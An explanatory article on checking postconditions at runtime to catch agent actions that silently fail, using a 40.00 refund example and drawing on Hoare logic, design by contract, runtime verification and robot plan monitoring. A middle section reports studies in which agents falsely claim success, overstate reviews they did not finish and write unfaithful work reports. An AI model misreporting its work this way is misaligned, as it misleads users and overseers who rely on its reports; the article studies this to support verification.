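# Checking postconditions at runtime to catch agent actions that did not do what was expected

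## What does it mean to check an action's postcondition?

A postcondition is a statement of what must be true after an action succeeds. Checking it at runtime means looking at the state after the action and comparing it with that statement. Programmers have used postconditions to reason about code since the 1960s, and robot engineers have long compared the expected effect of a movement with the observed one. Runtime checks are now also used with AI models that take actions as well as write text. Such a model can issue a refund, edit a file or change a database, and any of these actions can go wrong without an error message.

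An agent is an AI model that pursues a task by choosing actions, seeing results and choosing again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model puts the user's request and a list of available tools into a text prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request to a program, service or device that reads or changes something. The surrounding program carries out any tool call, adds the tool's reply to the prompt and queries the model again. This can continue for hundreds of calls. The loop ends when the model returns a final message, such as Bolin's example "I added the architecture.md you asked for", and the basic loop has no step that checks whether the file exists.

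An agent learns what its action did only from the tool's reply. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool declare a name, a description, a schema (a required form) for its inputs and, optionally, a schema for its output. A failed call returns either a protocol error or a result with the flag isError set to true. None of the listed fields describes what the call should change in the world. The closest is an optional set of annotations about the tool's behaviour, which a client must treat as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. An output schema can establish that the reply has a "status" field containing a word, but that word may be "succeeded" even though a transfer moved no money. An action or reply that is wrong but carries no error signal is a silent failure, and silent failures are the main reason to check postconditions.

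### A refund of 40.00

Take a shop where a customer paid 100.00 for order 1007, and an agent must now refund 40.00 of it. No earlier refund exists. If the action works, the refunded total on the order rises by exactly 40.00, one refund record exists, the shop has sent the customer one email, and nothing else has changed. (That last clause is a frame condition, and it is harder to write than it looks.)

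An action can go wrong in many ways even when the reply reads "succeeded". The payment service may count in cents, so that a request for 40 refunds only 0.40. A retry after a slow connection may create a second refund. The mail system may send its message twice. The refund call may also reset the order's status, causing the warehouse to ship the goods again.

The notation for stating such expectations comes from the logic of programs. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) introduced the Hoare triple, now usually written {P} C {Q}, where P is the precondition, C the command and Q the postcondition. It means that if P is true before C starts, then Q is true when C finishes.

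Hoare's example is a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction, leaving a quotient q and a remainder r. The postcondition is that x = r + y × q and that r is smaller than y. This is a relation that must hold for any inputs, not a set of particular values. The triple means only that the postcondition holds if the program finishes, so it is still true when y is 0, even though the program then subtracts 0 forever.

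The notation was powerful because one could prove a triple from the text of the program, without running it. If a line gives a variable a new value, the postcondition will hold after the line runs if it holds beforehand with the new value substituted for the variable. Suppose the whole refund were the line total := total + 40, and let t be the total at the start. The postcondition is total = t + 40. Replacing total with total + 40 gives total + 40 = t + 40, which simplifies to total = t. This is true at the start by definition, so the line is correct for every t.

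We have no such text to reason from when an agent issues a refund. The payment service runs on someone else's machines, and a language model generates the order number and the amount. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) calls formally verifying such models before deployment impractical because their internal reasoning is opaque. The remaining option is to observe what they do.

### Contracts in running programs

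Eiffel, a programming language designed by Bertrand Meyer, lets programmers write both preconditions and postconditions in the program itself. Meyer's 1992 paper *Applying "Design by Contract"* explains the idea with the example of a Paris courier, where each side's obligation benefits the other. The client hands over a package of no more than 5 kilograms and pays 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours, but need not deal with packages that are too heavy or unpaid.

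In Eiffel the word "require" introduces the precondition of a routine (a named piece of code that other code can call) and "ensure" introduces its postcondition. The word "old", which may appear only in a postcondition, stands for a value as it was when the call began. Meyer's routine for adding a child to a node of a tree ensures that child_count = old child_count + 1. In the same manner, and slightly simplified, a contract for refunds would be:

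```
refund (order, amount)
    require
        amount > 0
        amount <= order.paid - order.refunded
    ensure
        order.refunded = old order.refunded + amount
        order.refund_records = old order.refund_records + 1
        order.refund_emails = old order.refund_emails + 1
```

The postcondition needs the "old" value because the shop may have refunded part of the order before. If it had already refunded 10.00, the right total afterwards would be 50.00, and a check for a total of 40.00 would reject a correct refund.

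Under Meyer's contracts, a broken precondition is a bug in the caller, and a broken postcondition is a bug in the supplier, the routine the caller relied on. The agent is therefore at fault if it requests 140.00 on an order worth 100.00, while the service is at fault if the agent correctly requests 40.00 and the service returns 0.40.

The rule applies less well to agents. Suppose the task calls for a refund of 40.00 but the agent requests 4.00. The service refunds 4.00, which satisfies the contract above but leaves the customer 36.00 short. To catch this, the postcondition has to take the amount from the task, not from the agent's request. Meyer also treated every violation as a bug for a programmer to fix, but a postcondition on a live order may be false because a colleague edited the order in the same minute.

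Meyer called runtime monitoring "a way to call the developer's bluff" and saw debugging as its main use. Eiffel lets the developer choose how much to monitor. In 1992 it checked only preconditions by default, because a released library has presumably lost most of its bugs, while the code that calls it may still be new. That default looks wrong for an agent. The fault can arise on any call, so the postcondition check has to stay on after the software goes into use.

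Some recent work applies the same notation to language models. *ToolGate* (2026) attaches a triple to each tool, and *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) gives each request to a model its own contract. In both, the postcondition tests what the call returns. The refund needs a further check because the reply may not match the order.

### Judging one run

*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines runtime verification as the study of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given property. A monitor reads the run so far and gives a verdict on that run alone, whereas a proof has to cover every run the program could ever have. The monitor needs neither the source code nor a model of the system, but a verdict of true on order 1007 does not guarantee that order 1008 will also satisfy the property. *SoK* (2026), a survey of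 formal methods for fact-checking, accordingly treats runtime verification as a complement to proof, not a substitute, for pipelines that contain a large language model.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, argue that allowing only two verdicts, true and false, is misleading, and add a third, "inconclusive", or unknown. The verdict is true if every possible continuation of the run satisfies the property, false if none does, and unknown otherwise.

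Suppose a clause requires the shop to send exactly one email. The verdict is unknown before any email goes out and remains unknown after the first, since a second may follow. A second email makes the verdict permanently false. Without a time limit, the verdict can never become true. Requiring exactly one email within ten minutes of the refund fixes this, because the verdict is settled by minute ten. The problem is common without such limits. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) cites a count in which 43 of 97 formulas from a collection of typical specifications leave a monitor at "inconclusive" whatever happens. One such property is that an answer eventually follows every request.

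A verdict can be unknown because work is unfinished, but also because a monitor usually sees only part of what the system does, a point Bollig (2026) stresses in *Runtime Verification*. If a run with an error and a run without one look identical to the monitor, waiting will not separate them. A verifier (the code, model or person that gives the verdict) with no access to the shop's mail log has this problem. It cannot give a verdict on the email, however long it watches order 1007.

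Programs usually expect a yes or a no, so an unknown verdict can easily get converted to true or false. Counting unknowns as true lets silent failures through, while counting them as false produces false alarms, which are verdicts of false on actions that worked. An agent that acts on a false alarm may refund the customer twice.

### The check, step by step

For order 1007 the whole procedure has six steps.

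1. Declare. Someone or something writes down the four expected effects before the action. A declaration made afterwards is too easy to fit to whatever happened.
2. Record the state before. The verifier reads the order and stores the refunded total (0.00), the number of refund records (0), the number of refund emails (0) and the other fields of the order. Without this record "rises by exactly 40.00" has no meaning.
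3. Act. The agent calls the refund tool and gets a reply.
4. Read the state after. The verifier queries the order and the mail log again and does not rely on the reply. The reading must itself change nothing. Meyer gave the same warning about functions inside assertions, which can alter the very state that they are there to test.
5. Compare, clause by clause.
6. Respond. On true the agent carries on. On false or unknown, something else has to happen, such as another look, a repair or a call to a person.

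Suppose that the refund goes through but the mail log does not respond in time. The comparison then comes out like this:

| Clause | Before | Expected after | Observed after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunded total | 0.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 | true |
| Refund records | 0 | 1 | 1 | true |
| Refund emails | 0 | 1 | no response from the log | unknown |
| Other fields of the order | stored copy | same as the copy | same as the copy | true |

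All four clauses must hold, so one false clause makes the verdict false. Here no clause is false but one is unknown, so the verdict is unknown. The last row is also weaker than it seems, because it covers only the fields that the verifier stored, and a change to the customer's other orders would go undetected.

### Before the action, after it, and at the end of the task

A developer can place checks at several points in the agent's loop. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents has hooks, which run the developer's own code at set moments, including before a tool runs, after it returns and when the agent finishes. A postcondition check goes in the hook that runs after the tool returns. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization*, this hook fires once a tool "completes successfully" and receives the tool's output. The code therefore starts with the tool's reply and must query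 the order to check whether the refund exists.

A check before the action tests the precondition, or more loosely, whatever the call assumes. *StateMirror* (2026) tests the assumptions of a coding agent's proposed call against the current state of the workspace, such as which files exist and which packages are available, and counts the call as hallucinated if any of them is false. For the refund, such a check would test whether order 1007 exists and still has 40.00 left to refund. It can stop a bad action before it does any harm, but it cannot detect the action's effects, and its result can be out of date by the time the action runs. Meyer described this last problem for programs that run in parallel. A caller finds that a queue has room, another caller fills it, and the first caller's insertion then fails although its test was correct. The same can happen when two agents work on the same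 order.

A test at the end of the task checks the final result, so it can catch mistakes that no single action reveals, such as a refund the agent never issued. But after two hundred tool calls, it is hard to tell which one caused a wrong balance. It may also be too late to undo the harm, for example if the customer has already read a mistaken email.

The check after each action sits between the two, and it reduces some of the work of the next check. One of Hoare's rules is that if the postcondition of one step is the precondition of the next, the two steps together lead from the first step's precondition to the second step's postcondition. Suppose the agent's next action is to close the customer's complaint, which requires a completed refund. If the refund check returned true, that requirement has already been established, provided nobody changes the order in between.

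A postcondition check cannot make up for a wrong plan. If the customer wrote about order 1070 but the agent misread it as 1007, all four clauses of a postcondition the agent wrote can be true even though the money went to the wrong person. Only a check against the customer's message would find the error.

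## How often do agents miss that an action went wrong?

Postcondition checks matter partly because agents don't always notice failures on their own. They usually notice an error message, but they often miss a wrong reply that comes without one, and they sometimes report success on work that failed or that they never did.

The studies behind these statements measure three different errors. On order 1007, each can happen without the other two:

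| Error | Refunded on the order | Tool's reply | Agent's message to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action failed | 0.40 | 0.40 refunded | "Only 0.40 went through" |
| The reply was wrong | 40.00 | 4.00 refunded | "40.00 refunded", after a second look at the order |
| The report was wrong | 40.00 | 40.00 refunded | "50.00 refunded" |

One error often causes another. For example, an agent that believes the reply of 4.00 may wrongly refund a further 36.00.

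### When the reply is wrong

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested what agents do when a tool misbehaves. The 24 tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with simulated services such as a file system, a trading account and a travel booking site. Kraishan put a layer of code between the agent and these services. In each faulty trial it injected one of four faults, once, and later calls worked normally:

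- Timeout: the reply was a timeout error.
- Missing tool: the reply stated that the tool was unavailable.
- Renamed parameter: the reply rejected one of the call's inputs as unknown.
- Corrupted value: the call worked, but the reply contained a wrong value of the right type, such as a number moved by 20 to 60 percent or a list with an item missing.

In the corrupted-value case, only the reply was wrong, and the service ended up in the same state as after a successful call.

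Six models ran 1,920 trials, including some with no fault. Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the agent never made a call that would trigger the planned fault. A separate model then read the call, the reply and what the agent wrote next, and judged whether the agent had treated the reply as a problem. This model was not told whether there was a fault.

| Condition | Agent treated the reply as a problem | Final state matched a fault-free run |
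|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Corrupted value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents noticed 91.3% of the faults that came with an explicit error. The rate was almost the same for all three types of error, although a timeout calls for a retry and a missing tool calls for a new plan. Agents seem to react to the error message itself. When there was no error message, they missed the fault in 41% of trials.

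The 58.8% figure somewhat overstates how often agents noticed the corrupted value. Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded and nothing was wrong, so they would probably have done so in some of the corrupted trials anyway. The corrupted value raised the rate by 32 points above this baseline, compared with 64.5 points for an explicit error. On the other hand, an agent that noticed the fault but didn't mention it was counted as having missed it. The judging model also agreed with Kraishan's coding in only 85.9% of the 92 trials that both coded.

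The six models were Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each in an ordinary version and a reasoning version that writes out its thinking before it acts. The reasoning versions' rate of noticing faults was 9.3 percentage points lower than that of the ordinary ones. They changed their next action more often but recovered no more often. The exact rates may not hold for newer, stronger models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

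Recovery was harder to measure. Kraishan counted a trial as recovered if its final state matched that of a fault-free run by the same model on the same task. This avoids blaming the fault when the model could not do the task even without it. But language models choose their words partly at random, and Kraishan left that randomness on, so two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The figure was 84.4% for the ordinary Claude model and 41.7% for three of the others.

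A recovery rate of 59.6% after a timeout is therefore a loss of about 4 points from the fault-free rate, not 40 points from 100%, and a difference that small could be chance. Only the missing tool clearly made results worse. Comparing final states also can't show whether a run went wrong, because two different states may both be acceptable and two identical ones may contain the same mistake. A postcondition such as "the refunded total rises by exactly 40.00" avoids this problem because it needs no second run for comparison.

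The 60.4% for corrupted values does not reflect the harm of giving users wrong information. The fault changed only what the agent read, so the final state could be correct even when the agent told the user the wrong balance.

Asking the agent to check its results did not clearly improve detection. Kraishan added a line to the prompt of the two Claude versions, telling them to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. In another 240 trials per version with this line, detection rose by 0.6 points for the ordinary version and 2.5 points for the reasoning version, and both changes could be due to chance. Detection of corrupted values went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

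In an earlier experiment by Sun and colleagues, a short warning helped models spot wrong outputs, but those models only had to accept or reject one output at a time. Kraishan suggests that a general instruction to check may be less effective when the agent is carrying out a longer task.

The agent may also have missed errors simply because the prompt did not ask it to write down an expected value beforehand or to read the state a second time. Rereading a reply of 32.50 will not reveal that the real balance is 45.00.

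Real tools also give wrong or incomplete replies when no one has injected a fault. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited 15 scientific resources that agents can reach through a collection called ToolUniverse and confirmed 91 silent failures by hand. Fifty-two arose in the interface that programs use to query the resource, and 25 in the wrapper, the code that connects this interface to the agent. In one case, the interface returned an empty "organism" field for a biological model, although the resource's website showed the organism. A typical risk is that an interface returns only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent presents them as the full set.

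The agent in this audit generally disclosed loud failures, such as a refused login, but often did not disclose silent ones, which fits Kraishan's result. Singh and colleagues report this as an observation and give no count. The 91 failures also don't show how often the agent fails in ordinary use, because the team built its test cases around gaps it already suspected.

### When the action fails

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a customer who wants a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the booking and tells the customer that it has added the request, but the booking's special requests field is still empty.

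The ThinkingBox test environment catches such cases by comparing the final records with the expected ones. It resets the records before each run, so any change must come from that run. The benchmark has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm.

Checking the agent's tool calls would be easier, but it can reject correct runs and accept incorrect ones. A test that requires a fixed order of calls rejects an agent that reads the support ticket before the booking, even if the result is right. If the test only requires a valid call, an agent can pass after updating the wrong customer's record. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) found that many failed runs ended cleanly after valid calls that had changed records.

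They also sorted the failed runs by their main visible problem. Averaged over 14 models, 79.9% of failures involved a tool error, an unmet precondition or a failed lookup, and the agent did not recover. In 10.3% a call succeeded but left the records wrong, in 7.0% the agent's response was incomplete or contradictory, and in 2.9% the agent never attempted the required change. Most failures therefore left some sign in the run's log, and the agent either didn't deal with it or carried on as if the action had worked.

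Silent wrong updates also seem to be rarer in stronger models. Claude Opus 5 failed 33.5% of its runs, and wrong updates were the main problem in 2.0% of those failures, or about 0.7% of all runs. For o3-pro, an older OpenAI model, they were the main problem in about 22% of all runs. These figures may be too low because each run has only one label, so a run with both a tool error and a wrong update may count only as a tool error.

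Results varied across the 20 repetitions of each task, which is another reason to check live actions. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs but completed only 47.5% of tasks on all 20 attempts. In Microsoft's first set of results, GPT-5.4 always passed 128 of the 507 tasks, never passed 45, and passed the other 334 only some of the time. A shop therefore could not conclude from a successful test before release that today's refund worked.

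*STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 40 tasks with real calendars, email, notes and reminders. Missing, incomplete or misdirected writes to these applications appeared in 95.4% of the runs that did not pass. A run could have several errors, and 75.0% also had output in the wrong format, so the write errors may not have caused all of these failures.

The same team then had two models describe the changes in text instead of making them. Scores rose by 6.93 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 4.83 points for Qwen3.5-Plus. Grading only the text would therefore have credited the models with work they could not carry out in the real applications. The main results rest on one run per task. The scores also reflect faults in the applications and the surrounding software, though a user whose calendar is left empty has the same problem whatever the cause.

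### When the report is wrong

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents claimed success after failing a task. Of 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, 1,730 ended in failure, as judged by the final state. The agent claimed success in 35.6% of these failures, admitted the failure or handed the customer over in 43.5%, and was ambiguous in the rest. Agents therefore falsely claimed success in about 6% of all conversations.

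The rate was just under half of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. The telecom result is encouraging for outside checks, but Advani warns that it comes from a single domain with only 15 such cases, and that telecom may differ in other ways. Across models, the rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose written reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked but no check that it had.

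Other models were poor at detecting these claims from the transcript. Advani tried five as judges, with several prompts, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. They tended to treat confident language as evidence of completion. A simple classifier based on word patterns scored 0.83, but when it flagged a tenth of conversations, half of those were false alarms.

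A report can also be wrong when no tool has failed. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, which asks agents to review a set of files and compares their final reports with the record of what they opened. The test is lenient, because a file counts as touched if the agent saw a single line unique to it. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs they explicitly claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% they did not mention that the review was incomplete.

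Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. The 12 models included Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, so the problem is not limited to older models. But the rates apply to demanding reviews, because Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to stress thoroughness after simpler tasks did not reliably produce false claims.

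A postcondition on the files would not catch this error, since reading a file leaves its contents unchanged. The verifier needs the log of tool calls.

Reports from ordinary work have similar faults. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24%. Some of these claims misdescribed work that was fine. One agent added four to-do files to six existing ones and reported a total of 14 instead of 10. Other claims made unfinished work look complete. One agent passed 225 tests and wrote "Done", but it had pushed its changes to the wrong place, so the requested update never arrived. A third agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" because a health check had passed, but that check had tested the previous version.

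Yang and colleagues had more success than Advani with a model as judge. Their detector, built on GPT-6 Astra, compared each claim with the record of the session. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model found 60% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The newer model and the more specific instructions may both explain the difference from Advani's result. The task was also different, since the detector had to decide whether the session's records supported a claim. A report that faithfully repeats a tool's wrong reply can therefore still pass.

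### Silent failures in a running system

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes 22 silent failures in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. In one, a malformed character caused a request to fail, and a logging mistake saved the error message as data. A model that was supposed to summarise the day's findings then read the message and wrote an analysis of a nonexistent "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system sent this analysis to the user as a routine digest.

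Only four of the 22 incidents involved this kind of invention. Eight came from skipped operating steps or diagnostic tools that could not detect the problem, five from errors lost between components, four from wrong assumptions about the system and one from a quirk of its environment. The incidents went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. A person reading the output discovered about 70% of them, while thousands of automated tests mostly continued to pass. This comparison is biased against the tests, because Wu studied only failures they had missed. All the evidence also comes from one system, which Wu operates.

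Some of the checks were themselves broken. During the 60-day backup failure, the operating system denied the diagnostic tools access, so they returned nothing. The diagnosis recorded this as normal, treating a verdict of "unknown" as "true". Elsewhere, 67 checks ran an empty piece of code for months and passed every time.

Wu also reviewed 15 incidents to see whether the checks in place beforehand could have caught them. The checks could not have fully caught any of the incidents, and 12 involved a kind of problem that nobody had thought to check for.

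## What has robotics learned from comparing expected with observed effects?

Robot engineers have compared expected and observed effects since about 1970, and two of their lessons carry over to software agents. The first is that, to keep a plan on track, a robot should check the facts that its remaining steps need, which is a different test from whether the last action worked. The second is that getting reliable facts from cameras and other sensors is much harder than comparing those facts with what was expected.

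Munson (1971) argued in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment* that a robot has to monitor whether its plan is succeeding, because its software cannot fully model the world outside. Munson distinguished the world from the robot's internal model of it, and an action from the robot's description of that action. The model may represent a closed door as open, or the description may wrongly specify that pushing a box always moves it. An agent working on order 1007 can likewise have an old copy of the order, or a wrong description of what the refund tool does.

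### Shakey's triangle table

Shakey was a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), with a television camera, touch sensors and a bar for pushing boxes. A program called STRIPS planned its actions, and another, PLANEX, supervised them. STRIPS described each action by its precondition, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. The added and deleted facts together amount to a postcondition. STRIPS already used them for planning, so PLANEX got its expected effects with no extra work.

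Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, explain the method with a robot in room R1 that must fetch a box from room R2. Door D1 joins the rooms. The plan has two actions:

1. Go through D1 from R1 to R2.
2. Push the box through D1 from R2 to R1.

PLANEX stored plans in a triangle table, a format the team tried at Munson's suggestion. Each row lists the facts needed at one point in the plan, and each column shows where those facts come from.

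| | Column 0: true at the start | Column 1: added by action 1 | Column 2: added by action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1: before action 1 | robot in R1; D1 joins R1 and R2 | | |
| Row 2: before action 2 | box in R2; D1 joins R1 and R2 | robot in R2 | |
| Row 3: goal | the object is a box | | box in R1; (robot in R1) |

Action 1 needs the robot to be in R1 and the door to join the rooms. Both facts are true at the start, so they go in row 1, column 0. Action 1 adds "robot in R2", which the push needs, so that fact goes in row 2, column 1. The push also needs the box to be in R2 and the door to join the rooms. These facts go in row 2, column 0.

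The push deletes "robot in R2", so row 3 has nothing in column 1. It adds "box in R1" and "robot in R1", which go in column 2. The robot's position is in brackets because the goal is to have a box in R1, and nothing after the push depends on where the robot is.

Each row has a kernel, which is the rectangle of cells from that row down to the bottom and from column 0 to the row's last column. The kernel contains all the facts that must already be true for the rest of the plan to work. It leaves out facts that the remaining actions will make true.

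| Kernel | Facts that must be true | What PLANEX does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | the object is a box; box in R1 | stop, because the goal is reached |
| 2 | the object is a box; box in R2; D1 joins the rooms; robot in R2 | push the box |
| 1 | the object is a box; box in R2; D1 joins the rooms; robot in R1 | go through the door |

PLANEX checks the kernels from the highest-numbered down until it finds one that is true. It carries out the matching action, then searches again from the top. If no kernel is true, it calls STRIPS for a new plan.

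The same search rule covers four cases. If the robot hits the door frame and stays in R1, kernels 3 and 2 are false and kernel 1 is true, so it tries the door again. If it reaches R2 but the box does not move, kernel 2 is true and it pushes again. If it comes back to R1 without the box, kernel 1 is true and it repeats both actions. If somebody has already carried the box into R1, kernel 3 is true and the robot does nothing.

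Making a new plan after every action would have been simpler, but Fikes and colleagues thought it would take too much computation. Without reusing stored plans, STRIPS took 3 to 14 minutes to solve each of four test problems, though their plans had only four to seven actions, and it could not solve the fifth problem.

*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes how a longer task was expected to go. Shakey has to push three boxes together, but its model has box 1 in the wrong place, omits box 5 and shows a closed door as open. On its way to box 1, the robot bumps into box 5, photographs it and adds it to the model. The kernel for the first action is still true, so the robot sets out again. It finds nothing where box 1 should be, takes another picture and discovers that box 1 is already next to box 2. PLANEX therefore skips the push meant to bring them together.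 At the closed door no kernel is true, so STRIPS plans a detour through another room, and the last action of the original plan then completes the task.

Fikes compared kernels to the assertions that programmers attach to points in a program to prove it correct. PLANEX computes kernels backwards, starting with the facts that the goal requires. For each earlier action, it removes the facts that the action adds and inserts the action's preconditions. Hoare's rule for a line of code also works backwards.

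### An action can succeed while the plan fails

Checking an action's declared effects can give a different result from checking the next kernel. Suppose the robot pushes the box into R1 but gets stuck on the R2 side of the door. The declared effect "robot in R1" is false, so the action's postcondition is false. But the box is in R1, so kernel 3 is true and PLANEX stops.

Suppose the robot goes through the door as expected while somebody takes the box out of R2. Every declared effect of the action is true, but kernel 2 is false because there is no box to push. Checking only the action's declared effects would miss this, because none of them involve boxes.

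The same can happen with order 1007, where the agent's next step is to close the complaint. If a colleague has just refunded the 40.00 and the shop's system rejects the agent's refund request, the agent's action has failed, but it can still close the complaint. If the agent's refund succeeds but the customer has meanwhile reported a second fault, closing the complaint would be wrong.

A kernel cannot fully replace a postcondition, because it doesn't cover damage that no later step depends on. If the shop sends the customer two refund emails, no later step depends on there being only one, so a monitor like PLANEX would continue. That may be acceptable for a robot fetching boxes, but duplicate emails are a problem for a shop. An agent that works on live accounts needs the postcondition to find unwanted effects and something like a kernel to decide whether to continue.

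Kernels are also harder to get for a language-model agent. PLANEX had the whole plan in advance, with preconditions for every action. In the basic agent loop, the model chooses one call at a time, so there may be no list of remaining steps to work backwards from.

### SIPE and the facts it took for granted

PLANEX tested its kernels against Shakey's internal model rather than directly against the world, so in Fikes's example it relies on incorrect information about the door until the robot gets there.

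*Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) concentrated on what to do once correct facts are available. In SIPE, a later planning system from SRI, a person typed in whatever had unexpectedly changed. SIPE then assumed that the last action had worked as expected and inserted an imaginary "Mother Nature" action after it to account for the change. It could then trace the effects of that action through the plan as it would for any other.

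Each plan recorded which later step depended on which fact, so SIPE had to look for only six kinds of problem:

- The last action did not achieve its purpose.
- A fact that was already true, and that a later step still needs, has become false.
- An action is about to use something unknown, such as an object's location.
- A fact that the plan expected to find true later will now be false.
- The conditions that made a particular method suitable no longer hold.
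- Parallel branches of the plan no longer deliver all their results.

Only the first of these concerns whether the last action worked. The others can arise even if that action did exactly what was expected.

SIPE was designed to keep as much of the old plan as possible. It could substitute a different object, for example by taking a new screw from the hopper instead of searching for one the robot had dropped. It could also insert a new goal, or go back to a more general level of the plan and choose another method. If the main effect of a later action was already true, it looked for a way to shorten the plan. But it did not check for loops, so it could propose the same unsuccessful fix repeatedly.

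SIPE left out the step of turning a camera image into a fact such as "the box is in R1", which Wilkins called the "pixels to predicates" problem. It assumed that the facts typed into it were correct and, to a certain extent, complete, and that as little as possible had gone wrong. When told that block A was no longer on block B, it concluded that the top of B was clear, without checking whether B had moved as well. Further checks might have found more, but they can take up a lot of a robot's resources, and somebody has to know which ones are worthwhile.

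Software agents avoid part of this problem because they can read some results directly, such as the refunded total that a payment service stores as a number. They still have to decide what to query, and the answer may be out of date or wrong.

### Learning to recognise effects from images

A robot's internal sensors can indicate success when an action has failed. *ConditionNET* (Sliwowski and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a robot that should pick up a bottle of apple juice but takes the orange juice. The gripper closes and the force sensor registers a load, just as they would with the right bottle. Detecting this silent failure requires a camera and some way to identify the bottle.

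ConditionNET takes a camera image and a description of the action in ordinary language. It decides whether the image shows the action's precondition, its effect or neither. The same three-way split would be useful for a refund:

| Verdict | Picking up a cloth | Refunding 40.00 on order 1007 |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | cloth on the table, gripper empty | refunded total is 0.00 |
| Effect | cloth in the gripper | refunded total is 40.00 |
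| Neither | cloth missing | refunded total is 0.40 |

If ConditionNET outputs "precondition" after an attempt, the action has in effect not started, so the robot can usually try again. If it outputs "neither", the attempt or something else has changed the situation, and repeating the action may make things worse. In one demonstration, a person pushed the robot as it reached for a cloth. ConditionNET output "precondition", and the robot tried again and succeeded. In another, a person pulled the robot while it was pouring and caused a spill. ConditionNET output "neither", which triggered a recovery routine. A detector that only distinguishes success from failure would report failure in both cases.

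Sliwowski and Lee trained the system on recordings of a person remotely controlling a robot arm to pick up, place, pour and wipe. They collected 406 successful and 138 failed demonstrations and marked the stages before, during and after each action. They also reused images across actions, since the state after placing a bottle on a table is also the state before picking it up. Part of the training rewarded the model when the difference between its "before" and "after" images matched the description of the action.

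The ConditionNET paper compares its system with four others on these recordings and on FAILURE, an existing set of 235 demonstrations by another robot. Two of them add a small classifier to the general-purpose image models CLIP and DINO. FINO-Net labels eight frames from an action as success or failure. TP-VQA asks a general vision model a question about each declared fact.

| System | Anomalies, new recordings | Anomalies, FAILURE | Stage of action, new recordings | Stage of action, FAILURE |
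|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConditionNET | 97% | 89% | 99% | 88% |
| CLIP with classifier | 86% | 81% | 93% | 80% |
| DINO with classifier | 72% | 82% | 85% | 78% |
| FINO-Net | 74% | 79% | not applicable | not applicable |
| TP-VQA | 76% | 62% | 44% | 44% |

The figures are the share of correct verdicts. About 75% of the new demonstrations were successful, so a system that always answered "success" would score about as well as FINO-Net and TP-VQA. The comparison puts TP-VQA at a disadvantage because its vision model was not trained on these recordings. It handled questions about how objects were arranged but not questions about the robot, such as whether it was holding something.

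Sliwowski and Lee found that accuracy at detecting anomalies on the two datasets combined fell from 96% to 62% when they removed the part of the model that receives the description of the action. An image of a bottle on a table shows success if the robot was placing it and failure if the robot was picking it up. Other kinds of verifier have the same difficulty when they are given only the final state and not the expected effect.

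ConditionNET has several limits. The robot ignores anomalies during the main part of an action, because an image of a half-finished pour is ambiguous, so it responded to the spill only after the pouring stage had ended. It also waits for eight anomalous frames in a row before responding, to reduce false alarms. The model works poorly on types of robot not in its training data. It has no "unknown" answer, so it still gives one of its three answers when something blocks the camera.

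### Monitors made from the plan

*RVPLAN* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2022) shows how to generate a monitor's checks from the file of preconditions and effects that a planner already uses, instead of writing them by hand. Its example is a rover that inspects tanks of radioactive material on a grid and must keep out of cells with high radiation. For a move to the right, the generated rule requires that the last observation of the next cell showed it to be empty, and that the move's other preconditions also held when last observed. If radiation has spread into the cell since the plan was made, and the rover has observed this, the monitor reports a violation.

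The rule depends on someone or something making the observation, so a cell that was empty an hour ago still counts as empty if nobody has looked since. Like SIPE, the monitor receives facts instead of establishing them itself.

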